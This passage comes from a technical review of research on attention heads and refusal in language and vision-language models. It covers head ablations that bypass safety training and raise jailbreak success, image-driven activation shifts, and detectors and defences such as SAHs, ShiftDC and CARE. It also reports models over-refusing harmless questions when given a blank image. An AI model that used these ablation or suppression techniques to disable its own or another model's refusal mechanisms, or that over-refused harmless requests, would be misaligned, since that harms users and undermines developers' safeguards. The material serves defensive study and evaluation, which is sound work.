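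Heads may also work together. Testing every group is impractical, since a model with 1,024 heads has about 178 million groups of three. The Safety Attention Head Attribution Algorithm, or Sahara, builds one group a head at a time. In each round, it adds the head that changes the representation most when removed along with the heads already in the group. Building a group of three this way takes 3,069 tests.

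In Llama-2-7b-chat, removing a group of three heads raised the attack success rate to 0.72. Removing larger groups gave lower rates because the model began to output nonsense, which Zhou and colleagues count as a failed attack but Zheng and colleagues would have counted as a success. Zhou and colleagues also switched off each of the 1,024 heads in turn and found that most had a negligible effect on attack success, which is a much stronger control than one set of random heads. The ablated model did almost as well as before on five tests of question answering and reasoning.

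In Vicuna-7b-v1.5, switching off the head with the highest Ships score for each question raised the attack success rate from 0.27 to 0.55. This is relevant to LLaVA-1.5 because its language model is Vicuna.

Two other text-only studies also select heads by their link to refusal. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) ranks heads by their contribution to the activation direction associated with refusal, and finds that masking a few of them can bypass a model's safety training. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) looks for heads in reasoning models that attend strongly to an empty reasoning section when the request is harmful. The most influential of these heads were in the lower layers, and interventions on them confirmed that they support refusal.

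### What switching off a head means

The result of an ablation depends on how researchers switch off the head. Zhou and colleagues compared two methods. The first flattens the attention weights, so the head averages over all earlier tokens instead of picking out particular ones. The second leaves the head's weights alone and shrinks its output almost to zero. The table shows the average change in the attack success rate against Llama-2-7b-chat on two sets of harmful questions, Malicious Instruct and JailbreakBench.

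| How they chose the heads | Flattened attention | Shrunken output |
|---|---|---|
| Once for the whole dataset | +0.68 and +0.63 | +0.02 and 0.00 |
| Separately for each question | +0.46 and +0.50 | +0.22 and +0.30 |

The top ten heads under the two methods barely overlapped. Zhou and colleagues conclude that these heads matter because they extract information about harm from the prompt. A head with flattened attention still sends output to later layers, but the output no longer singles out the harmful words. If the output instead shrinks to zero, later layers may get the information elsewhere, since large models have many redundant parts.

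Zheng and colleagues write that they set the activations to zero, and also that they scaled down "the parameter matrix of self-attentions". A head has several such matrices. Scaling the value matrix would shrink the head's output, while scaling the query or key matrix would flatten its attention. In the results above, one of these had a large effect and the other had almost none.

Removing the heads' outputs also has little effect in newer text-only models. In *Attention Is Where You Attack* (2026), zeroing up to 20 safety heads reversed at most one of the 39 to 50 refusals in each of three models. But this result doesn't prove that the heads are irrelevant, because language models can compensate for missing components. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* lists this self-repair among the limits of its ablations.

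### Heads that jailbreaks suppress and heads that stay active

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse, often by wrapping the request in a template such as a fictional scenario. In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) examined which heads change when a jailbreak succeeds. Using two text-only models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat, they compared benign instructions, harmful requests that the model refused, and jailbreak versions of the same requests that it answered. Successful jailbreaks were rare. About 10,000 attempts produced 176 usable pairs of refused requests and successful jailbreaks for Llama-3 and 378 for Llama-2.

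They first computed a refusal direction, the difference between the model's average hidden states for harmful and benign instructions at a middle layer. From each head's weights they then worked out which direction in its output feeds into the refusal direction. The score of a head is the inner product of the two vectors:

$$s_h(x) = \langle o_h(x),\, r_h \rangle$$

Here $o_h(x)$ is the head's output at the end of prompt $x$, and $r_h$ is the direction for that head. A high score means the head pushes the model towards refusal.

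To compare two kinds of prompt, Yin and colleagues estimate the distribution of a head's scores for each and measure how much the two distributions overlap:

$$\mathrm{OVL} = \int \min(p_1(x), p_2(x))\, dx$$

An overlap of 1 means the distributions are identical, and 0 means they are completely separate. Yin and colleagues call a head discriminative if its overlap between harmful and benign prompts is below 0.5. For two bell curves of equal width, an overlap of 0.5 means their averages are about 1.35 standard deviations apart. A classifier that uses only a discriminative head's score would be right at least 75% of the time on balanced data.

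Yin and colleagues then checked whether jailbreaks changed the discriminative heads, using the same threshold of 0.5 for the overlap between plain harmful requests and successful jailbreaks. They call heads whose scores fell adversarially compromised heads, and heads whose scores rose safety-aligned heads. They abbreviate the second term to SAHs, which is unrelated to Zheng and colleagues' detector of the same name.

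| | Llama-3-8B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Heads analysed | 416 | 480 |
| Little change under attack | 80 | 43 |
| Weaker under attack (adversarially compromised) | 21 | 20 |
| Stronger under attack (safety-aligned) | 17 | 19 |

Jailbreaks suppressed only 18% of the discriminative heads in Llama-3 and 24% in Llama-2. The compromised heads were mostly in early layers and the safety-aligned heads in middle layers. The counts depend heavily on the threshold. Llama-3 has 7 compromised and 8 safety-aligned heads at a threshold of 0.4 instead of 0.5, and 45 and 51 at 0.6. Yin and colleagues report that their main conclusions hold across this range.

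To test causation, Yin and colleagues weakened the refusal signal in the compromised heads while the model read ordinary harmful requests. Attack success rose from about 0% to 99.5% in Llama-3 and to 83.7% in Llama-2. The same intervention on an equal number of random heads produced only 4.0% and 10.2%. In a test of 50 requests on Llama-3-70B, attack success rose from about 6% to about 98%, although this larger model needed about five times as many heads weakened to reach 95%. The results show that suppressing these heads is enough to make a model comply, but Yin and colleagues don't claim that real jailbreaks work only in this way.

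They tested the safety-aligned heads differently, by suppressing them during successful jailbreaks and measuring the average activity of heads in later layers. That activity fell by 18% in Llama-2 and 14% in Llama-3. They didn't measure the effect on refusal or include a random-head control. The jailbreaks had already reduced this activity by 44% in Llama-2 and 28% in Llama-3 compared with plain harmful requests. The signal that remains during a jailbreak is therefore weaker than the original one, and most of it doesn't depend on the safety-aligned heads.

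Yin and colleagues also traced each head's score back to individual words. Compromised and safety-aligned heads reacted similarly to the words of the harmful request. The words of the jailbreak template lowered the scores of the compromised heads by a median of about 1.5 standard deviations and raised those of the safety-aligned heads by about the same amount. The safety-aligned heads may therefore respond to the style of jailbreaks as well as to harm. The three groups of prompts can't test this because none of them contains harmless requests in jailbreak templates.

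### A detector that needs no training

Yin and colleagues used the surviving signals to build a detector. It projects the output of each component onto the refusal direction and expresses the result in standard deviations above the average for benign prompts. It keeps the components for which the overlap between harmful and benign prompts is below 0.3. The final score $Z$ is the average of the $m$ highest values among them:

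$$Z = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i \in \text{top-}m} z_i$$

For Llama-3-8B, the detector flags a prompt when $Z$ exceeds 1.262. Yin and colleagues call the method training-free because it doesn't fit a classifier, but it needs labelled prompts to select the components and set the threshold.

The detector uses far more than the safety-aligned heads. For Llama-3-8B it averages the top $m = 875$ of 1,055 candidate components. The model has only 1,024 heads, so the candidates must include other components or several readings per head. Yin and colleagues write that $m$ is typically much smaller than the number of candidates, but it is at least 80% of the candidates in three of their seven models. In those three, the detector is closer to a readout of the whole network than of a few specialised heads.

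The detector was tested on ten datasets with equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts, and its performance was reported as macro-F1. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged prompts that are harmful, and recall, the share of harmful prompts that the detector flags. Macro-F1 averages this score with the equivalent score for benign prompts. The overall result is the average across datasets, weighted by their size.

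| Model | The model's own refusals | Detector |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.797 | 0.888 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.664 | 0.752 |
| Gemma-2B | 0.470 | 0.853 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.506 | 0.860 |

WildGuard, a model trained specifically to moderate prompts and replies, scored 0.880 on average. The detector on Llama-3-8B matches that average, but WildGuard scored higher on the WildGuardTest dataset, 0.887 to 0.820.

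SALAD-Bench supplies 39% of all prompts, so it strongly affects the average. The detector scored 0.964 on it with Llama-3-8B and 0.649 with Llama-2-7B, which accounts for about 0.12 of the 0.14 gap between the two models' averages. On the jailbreak prompts from HarmBench, the detector on Llama-2-7B scored 0.797, below the 0.832 for the model's own refusals.

The detector also has a problem with false alarms. On OR-Bench-Hard-1K, a set of harmless prompts that models often refuse, the detector on Llama-3-8B correctly passed only 41.8%, though this was more than the 32.9% that the model itself accepted.

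### Carrying a signal and causing refusal

Zheng and colleagues' results on MM-SafetyBench show that heads can carry information about harm without causing refusal. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 87% of the harmful questions with combined pictures, yet a classifier on its safety heads separated harmful from benign prompts with 95% accuracy. An ablation can show that these heads have a modest causal role, but their activity alone is not enough to produce a refusal.

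A head that signals harm without causing refusal may be a better choice for a detector than one that also causes it. A successful jailbreak prevents refusal, and the heads that drive refusal are an obvious place for it to act. If a detector relied on Yin and colleagues' adversarially compromised heads, their scores would fall when a jailbreak succeeds. Heads that stay active under attack would still give a warning, and the detector can then block the prompt without relying on the model's own refusal mechanism.

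The drawback of this choice is that a head with no role in refusal may respond to something that merely accompanies harm, such as the wording of a template. The signal may also be less robust than it looks, because the jailbreaks in Yin and colleagues' study were designed to prevent refusals, not to evade the detector. An attacker who knew which components the detector uses could try to suppress those as well.

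To change the model's behaviour, researchers need the heads that cause refusal, because strengthening a head whose activity only indicates that a prompt is harmful might have no effect on the reply.

### Tests in vision-language models

*Self-Aware Safety Augmentation* comes closest to testing this distinction in models that take images. It used the dataset version of Ships to rank heads on 100 MM-SafetyBench prompts that the model refused, and excluded heads that also ranked high on ordinary questions about images. Switching off the five top-ranked heads raised attack success on previously refused prompts by 59% in LLaVA-1.5-7B and 67% in MiniGPT-v2. The paper's introduction gives an average increase of 47%, which would be consistent with a rise of about 15% in Qwen-VL, the third model in the study.

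The study doesn't report a control that ablates random heads. Such a control would show how much of the increase in attack success comes from disturbance alone, since attack success on previously refused prompts starts at zero and any disturbance can only raise it. The refused prompts are also unusual, because both models answered more than 97% of the MM-SafetyBench prompts with combined pictures.

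The location of the heads is consistent with Yin and colleagues' results. The heads that mattered most for refusal were concentrated in earlier layers. By contrast, a plot of MiniGPT-v2's hidden states showed harmful and benign prompts separating most clearly around layer 15 of 32 and mixing again in later layers. *Self-Aware Safety Augmentation* interprets this as the model judging safety before it fully understands the prompt. However, the plot shows whole layers, so the study doesn't identify heads that carry the signal without affecting refusal.

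Fu, Lou and colleagues (2026) analyze neurons and layers in *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models*. Their method, CARE, starts with causal mediation analysis, which estimates how much an internal component contributes to an output by intervening on it. They tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision, both newer than the models Zheng and colleagues used, and had a separate model judge whether replies were harmful. In each model, attack success rose most when they blocked a few middle layers. In LLaVA-OneVision, harmful and benign prompts were also easiest to tell apart in these layers, an overlap that *Self-Aware Safety Augmentation* did not find. The two studies used different models, prompts and ablation methods, any of which could explain the disagreement.

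Fu and colleagues then compared the attention heads and feed-forward blocks of those layers in LLaVA-OneVision on the physical-harm questions of MM-SafetyBench. Disabling the feed-forward blocks raised attack success much more than flattening the attention weights did. A search limited to heads can therefore miss components that matter more for refusal. The comparison is uneven, though, because the experiment removed the feed-forward blocks entirely, while the attention heads still passed on an average of the earlier tokens.

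The second part of CARE changes the model's behaviour through these feed-forward blocks. It looks for directions $u$ along which activations vary much more for malicious prompts than for benign ones, by solving

$$C_m u = \lambda\, C_b u$$

where $C_m$ and $C_b$ are the covariance matrices of the activations for malicious and benign prompts. If the variance along a direction is 8 for malicious prompts and 2 for benign ones, $\lambda$ is 4. CARE suppresses the directions with the largest $\lambda$ while the model runs. Attack success on MM-SafetyBench fell from 36.5% to 9.1% in LLaVA-OneVision and from 36.3% to 8.7% in Qwen2.5-VL. Suppressing random directions left the rates at 35.8% and 36.1%, so the effect is specific to the directions that CARE found. MM-Vet scores fell by 3.2% and 5.7%.

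*When Safety Overrides Vision* (2026) found a causal role for refusal representations in late layers, in a different setting. Vision-language models often declined to answer ordinary questions about images when an instruction emphasised safety. Suppressing the refusal representations made the models answer many more of these questions correctly, and amplifying them made the models decline more often.

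None of these studies measures how far the heads from Zheng and colleagues' few-example search overlap with the heads that Ships selects in the same vision-language model. To test directly whether the heads in the SAHs detector help cause refusal, researchers could ablate each set, compare the results with ablating random heads from the same layers, and score the answers with a judge that can tell a harmful answer from nonsense.

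## Comparisons of a model with and without images or safety training

Zheng and colleagues argue that adding images to a language model reduces its number of safety heads and so makes it easier to attack. They compared LLaVA-1.5-7B in three conditions, and the number of safety heads and the refusal rate rose and fell together. Several features of the design could produce this correlation even if no heads were lost. Other researchers attribute the weaker safety to images shifting or diluting the model's activations, but they measured whole layers or image tokens, not heads.

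### Three conditions of LLaVA-1.5-7B

Zheng and colleagues probed LLaVA's attention heads on MM-SafetyBench in three conditions. In the first, the model received malicious prompts as text only. In the second, it received prompts with images. The third used a version of the model that Zong and colleagues had fine-tuned for safety on VLGuard.

| Condition | Refusal rate | Safety heads |
|---|---|---|
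| Text only | about 55% or 66% (images lowered it by 24%) | more than with images |
| With images | 41.92% | fewest |
| After safety fine-tuning | 81.28% | more than before fine-tuning |

Zheng and colleagues present the head results in a figure and report only the direction of each change in the text. They don't specify whether the 24% is relative or in percentage points. The text-only model refused about 55% of prompts if the 24% is relative and about 66% if it is in percentage points.

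The 41.92% figure is also hard to reconcile with their detection experiment, in which the same model refused only about 13% of the prompts with combined pictures. The comparison probably used a different mix of prompts.

### Why the comparison doesn't show a cause

The text-only condition uses the same LLaVA weights with a different prompt, not the language model from before developers added vision. To test whether adding vision removes safety heads, researchers would have to count those heads in both LLaVA and Vicuna, its original language model, using identical text prompts.

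That comparison matters because vision training may itself damage safety. The text-only LLaVA would already include any such damage. *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?* (2024) compared layers before and after vision training and found relatively low similarity in the layers that earlier work had linked to safety. The upper layers, 15 to 31, changed even more, but safety still declined when the researchers froze those layers. The researchers concluded that changes in the safety layers play a key role. However, other studies cited in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (Zou, Kang and colleagues, 2025) found that the language model loses little safety in this training.

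The wording of the prompts also differs between the first two conditions. MM-SafetyBench puts the harmful phrase in the picture, so a text-only prompt is harmful only if its wording includes that phrase. A head that responds to harmful words would separate the text-only prompts easily and do worse when the words move into a picture. Its count would change even if the head itself had not.

The number of safety heads also depends on an accuracy threshold. Suppose 30 heads each have a probe accuracy of 82% on text prompts and 79% on prompts with images. The count would fall from 30 to zero with a threshold of 80%, but stay at 30 with a threshold of 75%. The average accuracy or AUROC of all heads would show how much the signal had weakened.

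Images could also lower the count because the few-example search favours heads whose output varies mainly with harm, and with images that output can also vary with content, colour and layout. A head can therefore fail the few-example test with images even though a probe trained on plenty of data can still detect harm from its output just as well.

Safety information about images may also be spread over more components than safety information about text. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* found that, in its examples, removing the neurons linked to text safety turned refusals into answers, while removing those linked to visual safety did not change the behaviour. If attention heads follow the same pattern, fewer of them would pass when tested one at a time on image prompts, even if the heads together still carried the information.

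Fine-tuning changes much more than the number of safety heads. VLGuard contains about 3,000 training pairs that teach the model which requests to refuse and how to word the refusal, and the training can alter any weight. The extra safety heads could also result from the extra refusals. At the last prompt token, a model about to refuse probably has different activations from one about to answer, and a probe can pick up that difference.

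Finally, there are only three conditions, so the same one would have both the fewest safety heads and the lowest refusal rate about one time in three even if the two measures were unrelated.

### Activations that shift towards "safe"

Zou and colleagues matched their prompts more closely by replacing each image with a caption that the vision-language model had written for it. The two versions of a prompt therefore have similar content and differ mainly in form. They took the harmful prompts from the eight clearly harmful scenarios of MM-SafetyBench and the safe ones from LLaVA-Instruct-80k, a set of ordinary instructions used to train LLaVA. They used 160 instructions of each kind, with three types of image for each.

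They trained linear probes on the last-token hidden states of LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B. The table gives the probes' approximate accuracies in the middle layers.

| Probe trained on | Probe tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Text prompts | Text prompts | 90% |
| Text prompts | Image prompts | 60% |
| Image prompts | Image prompts | 65% |

The text-trained probe classified about 95% of the safe image prompts as safe, but also about 70% of the harmful ones. Zou and colleagues conclude that images shift activations towards the region the model associates with safe text, an effect they call safety perception distortion.

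The last row of the table shows that a uniform shift can't be the whole explanation. If an image moved every activation by the same amount, harmful and safe prompts would remain equally far apart, and a new probe trained on image prompts could recover the original 90%. Retraining recovered only about 5 of the 30 points lost. Harmful and safe prompts must therefore overlap more when images are present, which could happen if each picture moved the activations by a different amount.

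The 65% that Zou and colleagues found is surprisingly low. Zheng and colleagues reached 95% on MM-SafetyBench with a detector that read heads in the same LLaVA model. Zou and colleagues also drew their harmful and safe prompts from different datasets, which usually makes them easier to tell apart. Their low result may be due as much to their probes or prompts as to the model. They probed whole layers, so individual heads could still separate the two classes well.

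To connect the shift with refusals, Zou and colleagues compared two directions in activation space. Both start at the average harmful text prompt, with $s$ running to the average safe text prompt and $m$ to the average harmful image prompt. A higher cosine similarity between them means that the image moves activations more towards "safe". The similarity was above 0.7 for image prompts that the model answered and below 0.2 for those it refused. Blank images also moved activations towards "safe", which suggests that part of the effect comes from having an image at all.

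This correlation is weaker than it looks. Zou and colleagues grouped the prompts by whether the attack succeeded, so the attack success rates of the two groups are 100% and 0% by definition. The groups may also differ in topic or type of picture.

Their intervention, ShiftDC, provides better evidence. It compares the activation for an image prompt, $x_{vl}$, with the activation for its caption version, $x_{tt}$, and removes the part of the difference that lies along $s$:

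$$\hat{x} = x_{vl} - \frac{(x_{vl} - x_{tt}) \cdot s}{\lVert s \rVert^2}\, s$$

Suppose activations have two numbers, the first negative for harmful prompts and positive for safe ones, and $s = (4, 0)$. A harmful caption prompt gives $(-2, 1)$, and the image version gives $(1, 3)$, which looks safe. The image has moved the activation by $(3, 2)$. ShiftDC removes the part of this shift that lies along $s$, $(3, 0)$, and leaves $(-2, 3)$. This returns the activation to the harmful side and keeps the other information from the image in the second number.

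On MM-SafetyBench with combined pictures, ShiftDC lowered attack success against LLaVA-1.5-7B from 70.5% to 43.6%, compared with 49.2% for plain text questions. The benefit came almost entirely from the clearly harmful scenarios. Attack success fell from 78.3% to 7.2% on illegal activity but rose from 97.5% to 99.0% on financial advice. On FigStep, a set of harmful instructions written into pictures, attack success fell from 62.4% to 8.5%. The MM-Vet score barely changed, from 30.5 to 30.4.

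ShiftDC's correction gives the activation exactly the same component along $s$ as the caption prompt, so that component comes from how the model processes the caption. The results therefore show that this direction influences refusal, but not that the original image activation still contained a usable signal of harm.

### Risk signals that weaken in the image tokens

In *Risk Awareness Injection*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked at the image tokens of Qwen2-VL instead of the last prompt token. In each layer, they measured how similar the image tokens were to the model's own vectors for words such as "violence" and "illegal". The similarity was lower in attacks that succeeded than in attacks that the model refused. The gap was small in the first layers and grew with depth. They call this risk signal dilution and attribute it to visual features that mask the signs of risk.

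If they are right, every safety head could still work but have less to copy from the image. But they compared successful attacks with failed ones, not prompts with and without images, and they didn't measure heads. Similarity to a word's input vector is also a rough measure in deep layers, because a model may represent the same idea differently there.

Their remedy changes the image tokens before the first layer. It finds the few tokens that resemble an unsafe word and adds to each a small amount of that word's vector, in proportion to the similarity. On six categories of MM-SafetyBench, average attack success fell from 49.38% to 4.71% in Qwen2-VL-7B, although the main text gives 0.00% for the same model. In Qwen3-VL-8B, where it was only 7.47% to begin with, it fell to zero.

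These results are weak evidence for dilution. Wang and colleagues gave the models a system prompt that lists unsafe categories and tells them to refuse, so adding the vectors for such words may trigger that instruction. The method also worked with blank images, which contain no risk to amplify. On one set of jailbreak prompts with blank images, the attack success rate against Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 48.32% to 8.19%.

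Some of the reported numbers are also implausible. For DeepSeek-VL-7B, the attack success rate after the fix is about 15.3% of the original rate in every category, and separate measurements wouldn't produce such a constant ratio. In the malware category, the rate is 0.35% for one type of image, but the category has only 44 questions, so a single successful attack would give a rate of 2.27%.

### Images can also make a model refuse more

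Images don't weaken safety in every model, although researchers in this debate assume they do. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) sent four commercial models and seven open ones the same text with and without a blank white image. The table shows the share of 100 harmless but sensitive-sounding questions that each of four of these models refused.

| Model | Without image | With blank image |
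|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12% | 63% |
| GPT-4o mini | 12% | 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16% | 13% |

The open model Qwen3-VL-8B also refused these questions 28 to 32 percentage points more often when they came with a blank image. The extra input length didn't explain the increase, because the model refused 54% of the questions both without filler text and with enough filler to match the length of the largest image. With that image, it refused 86%.

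The blank image had the opposite effect on Pixtral-12B, another open model, raising attack success from 48% to 81%. It also raised attack success on LLaVA-1.5-7B by 39 points. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B showed no clear change.

An effect that can go in either direction is easier to explain by a shift in activations than by a loss of attention heads. A shift could move one model towards refusal and another towards compliance, whereas losing heads that support refusal should only make a model more permissive. Zhang and colleagues observed only the replies, so they couldn't test either explanation.

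The components that produce refusals also seem to remain in newer models, since the refusal direction in *When Safety Overrides Vision* still controlled answers to image questions in Qwen3-VL, LLaVA-v1.6 and Phi-3-Vision. Where a model has a weak point, it may be the signal that reaches these components.

### How to separate lost heads from shifted signals

The missing experiment would give one model each request in two forms, as text with a caption and as text with the image itself, and compare the same heads across both. Researchers would train a probe for each head on the text prompts and test it, unchanged, on the image prompts. They would then train a second probe for each head on the image prompts, with enough examples to detect a weak signal.

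| Text probe on image prompts | New probe on image prompts | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Accurate | The head's signal is intact |
| Inaccurate | Accurate | The signal has shifted inside a surviving head |
| Inaccurate | Inaccurate | The head has lost the signal |

Different heads in the same model could fall into different rows. Zou and colleagues ran both tests on whole layers, where both probes did badly, but some heads could still carry a readable signal that is lost when the heads' outputs are added together.

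To test whether these changes affect refusal, researchers could use activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. They would copy the safety heads' outputs from the text run into the image run and check whether refusals return, using random heads from the same layers as a control. Refusals might return even if the heads never lost their signal, so researchers would also need the probes to check whether the signal was lost.

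*When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2026) shows that such an experiment is feasible in vision-language models. It used patching in Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-3-12B on 2,000 pairs of prompts with the same text but different images. Most of the image's influence on the final token came through the text tokens, which had absorbed it in earlier layers. Patching only what the final token gets directly from the image would therefore miss much of the effect.

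## Detection tests on familiar kinds of prompt

Zheng and colleagues tested the SAHs detector on the same datasets its training examples came from. With the detector in place, three models answered fewer than 5% of the harmful prompts and at least 90% of the benign ones. These figures probably overstate how well the detector works, because the two halves of MM-SafetyBench differ in more than harmfulness and because harmful prompts are much rarer in ordinary use than in a test set.

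### From chosen heads to a classifier

After the search has picked $k$ heads, Zheng and colleagues join their outputs into one long vector and fit a single logistic regression to it. In the notation used for single heads, with a constant $b$ added, the probability that a prompt is harmful is

$$p = \mathrm{sigmoid}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{k} \langle w_i, a_i \rangle + b\right)$$

where $a_i$ is the output of the $i$-th chosen head at the last prompt token and $w_i$ holds the weights for that head. Each head contributes a score, and one strong score can outweigh several weak ones. Suppose three heads contribute 3.0, −0.5 and −0.6, and $b$ is zero. The sum is 1.9, which gives a probability of 0.87, so the detector flags the prompt. Under the voting rule of sparse attention vectors, two of the three heads would vote for benign and the prompt would pass.

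With 32 heads of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the regression has 4,096 weights, far more than the 464 prompts in the search set. It can therefore almost always separate its training prompts perfectly, so only its accuracy on other prompts is informative. Zheng and colleagues write that the detector trains on a "new set" but don't describe it. The search and test sets together contain all the harmful questions in MM-SafetyBench, so the detector most likely trains on the search set again. If it trained on test questions, the results below would be inflated.

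On the same activations, attack success against LLaVA was 3.57% with logistic regression, 4.53% with a small neural network and 5.25% with a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary with the widest margin between the classes. Logistic regression was also the fastest, at 0.07 seconds. There are no pass rates for the other two classifiers, so it is unclear whether they separate the classes less well or just flag fewer prompts of both kinds.

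### What happens after a flag

When SAHs flags a prompt, it adds a note to the prompt and starts the generation again. The note warns that the input is unsafe, tells the model to refuse immediately and gives it the sentence to use. For all other prompts, the note tells the model that the input has passed a safety check and asks for a thorough, complete response. Zheng and colleagues chose this design over outright blocking so that the model would refuse fewer benign requests.

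For a flagged prompt, the two designs have nearly the same result, because a model that follows the note doesn't judge the request itself. The second note, which tells the model that a prompt is safe, matters more. It may lead the model to answer benign prompts that it would otherwise refuse, which would explain why LLaVA's pass rate on VLGuard rose from 97.85% to 98.92% with SAHs. However, the model also receives this note with harmful prompts that the detector misses. Zheng and colleagues don't compare replies to missed prompts with and without the note, so it could be making those replies worse.

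Because of the notes, the published rates measure the whole defence, not just the detector. A harmful prompt counts as blocked if the detector flags it and the model follows the note, or if the detector misses it and the model refuses anyway. Some of the accuracy figures seem to measure something else. For Qwen-VL-Chat on MM-SafetyBench, SAHs blocked 96.54% of the harmful prompts and passed 96.49% of the benign ones, so its accuracy must lie between those two numbers, but Zheng and colleagues report 94.59%. They may have calculated accuracy from the detector's decisions, before the model wrote its reply.

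### Attack success and pass rates

The main comparison is with the unmodified models and with AdaShield, a defence that adds a warning to every prompt and has no detector. Each cell gives the attack success rate followed by the pass rate, in percent.

| Dataset and model | Unmodified | AdaShield | SAHs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 87.21 / 94.94 | 14.76 / 66.85 | 3.57 / 90.03 |
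| MM-SafetyBench, MiniGPT4-7B | 77.74 / 93.39 | 8.59 / 56.96 | 4.77 / 91.62 |
| MM-SafetyBench, Qwen-VL-Chat | 91.85 / 97.14 | 3.89 / 36.73 | 3.46 / 96.49 |
| VLGuard, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 83.87 / 97.85 | 66.13 / 96.06 | 2.55 / 98.92 |
| VLGuard, MiniGPT4-7B | 46.42 / 99.11 | 5.02 / 80.82 | 1.72 / 99.28 |
| VLGuard, Qwen-VL-Chat | 56.81 / 97.85 | 7.71 / 95.70 | 1.24 / 97.75 |

The results for Qwen-VL-Chat on MM-SafetyBench show why pass rates matter. AdaShield and SAHs stopped almost the same share of attacks, but with AdaShield the model answered only about a third of the benign prompts. Two defences that check the model's finished reply did little to protect LLaVA on this dataset. Attacks still succeeded 83.04% of the time with the method from *Eyes Closed, Safety On* and 63.39% of the time with MLLM-Protector, which uses a separate model to detect harmful content.

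The dictated refusal contains "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", both on Zheng and colleagues' list of refusal phrases. Errors in phrase matching are therefore less likely to affect the low attack success rates for SAHs than the rates for the unmodified models.

Zheng and colleagues write that they report MM-SafetyBench results on the 1,448 test questions, but the rates for the unmodified models and AdaShield mostly correspond to whole numbers of prompts out of 1,680, the size of the full dataset. SAHs and the alternatives may therefore have been tested on slightly different prompts, but this could not explain a gap of 80 points.

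Zheng and colleagues also report that SAHs, with 10% of the training data, does better than fine-tuning the model for safety. On attack success alone, fine-tuning does at least as well. Zong and colleagues used it to reduce LLaVA-1.5-7B's rate of answering harmful instructions in VLGuard from 87.46% to 0.90%, compared with 2.55% for SAHs. The two teams use different phrase lists, so a gap this small doesn't show which method is better. Fine-tuning took less than an hour on two GPUs but, unlike SAHs, it changes the model's weights.

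### Speed and general ability

On MM-SafetyBench, SAHs ran faster than the unmodified model, partly because many of the test's prompts are harmful and a flagged prompt gets a one-sentence refusal instead of a long reply. In ordinary use, where most prompts are benign, the defence would probably be slightly slower, because the model has to read each prompt twice, once for the detector and once with the note attached, before it writes a reply of normal length.

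The models' general ability hardly changed. On MM-Vet, LLaVA's score went from 31.7 to 32.2 and MiniGPT4's from 26.3 to 25.3, while Qwen-VL-Chat's stayed at 47.9. Zheng and colleagues also tested the models on MME, a set of 2,374 yes-or-no questions about images, where total scores changed by at most 12 points (LLaVA's fell from 1,755 to 1,743).

Scores on some parts of MME changed much more than the totals. LLaVA's score for commonsense reasoning fell from 121 to 92, and its score for judging positions rose from 123 to 153. Zheng and colleagues used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, so the same prompt should produce the same answer, and these changes almost certainly come from the added notes. Telling a model that a harmless question is safe can thus change its answer, although here the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

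These tests are also easy for a detector. MM-Vet and MME contain ordinary questions about images, and Zhao and colleagues had already found that such questions are very easy to tell apart from harmful prompts. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how well a detector handles benign requests that resemble harmful ones.

### Sorting prompts into 13 scenarios

Zheng and colleagues also trained a classifier on the safety heads to identify the type of harm. It sorts prompts into the 13 scenarios of MM-SafetyBench and a benign class. They drew the same number of training examples from each class and tested on the rest. The last row of the table gives the estimated accuracy of a classifier that labels every prompt benign, assuming the test set contains all the remaining prompts.

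| Accuracy (%) by share of data used for training | 5% | 10% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 62.7 | 74.5 | 79.9 |
| MiniGPT4-7B | 47.2 | 54.1 | 64.2 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 60.0 | 65.5 | 73.5 |
| Every prompt labelled benign (estimate) | 52 | 55 | 68 |

The estimate is high because equal sampling takes 13 harmful prompts for every benign one, which leaves mostly benign prompts for the test. By this measure, the MiniGPT4 classifier is worse than a constant guess. But overall accuracy is a poor measure here because the classifiers recognise the harmful scenarios. The LLaVA version correctly classified 85% of the prompts in an average scenario. It also put 21% of the benign prompts into a harmful scenario, about twice the share the two-class defence refused.

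Malware was the weakest scenario for LLaVA. The classifier found 80% of the malware prompts, but only 18% of the prompts it labelled as malware were malware prompts. The paper gives an F1 score of 0.70 for this class, but those two percentages give 0.29.

The best result, for LLaVA on the health consultation scenario, is also the most suspicious. The classifier identified every prompt in that scenario, and 95% of the prompts it gave that label belonged there. Many of these questions are harmless in themselves, as Liu and colleagues note about their key phrases. The benign half of the dataset also contains health questions, yet the classifier almost never mistook a prompt from the harmful half for a benign one. It may have learned to recognise requests for personal medical advice, and it may also have learned to tell Liu and colleagues' prompts from Zhao and colleagues' prompts. It identified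 only 70% of the prompts in the physical harm scenario, where the requests are clearly harmful.

### Granite Vision

*Granite Vision* extends the evidence to a 2025 IBM model with about 3 billion parameters. IBM used labelled examples from VLGuard's training set to select heads with the sparse attention vector method, then classified prompts from the test set by a vote among those heads. The vote was 96.2% accurate, compared with 86.0% for the model's own answers.

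The test differs from the one for SAHs, so the scores are hard to compare. Like Mitra and colleagues, IBM asked the model directly whether the image and instruction were harmful and had it answer yes or no. A deployed system would need a separate pass through the model to ask this about every prompt.

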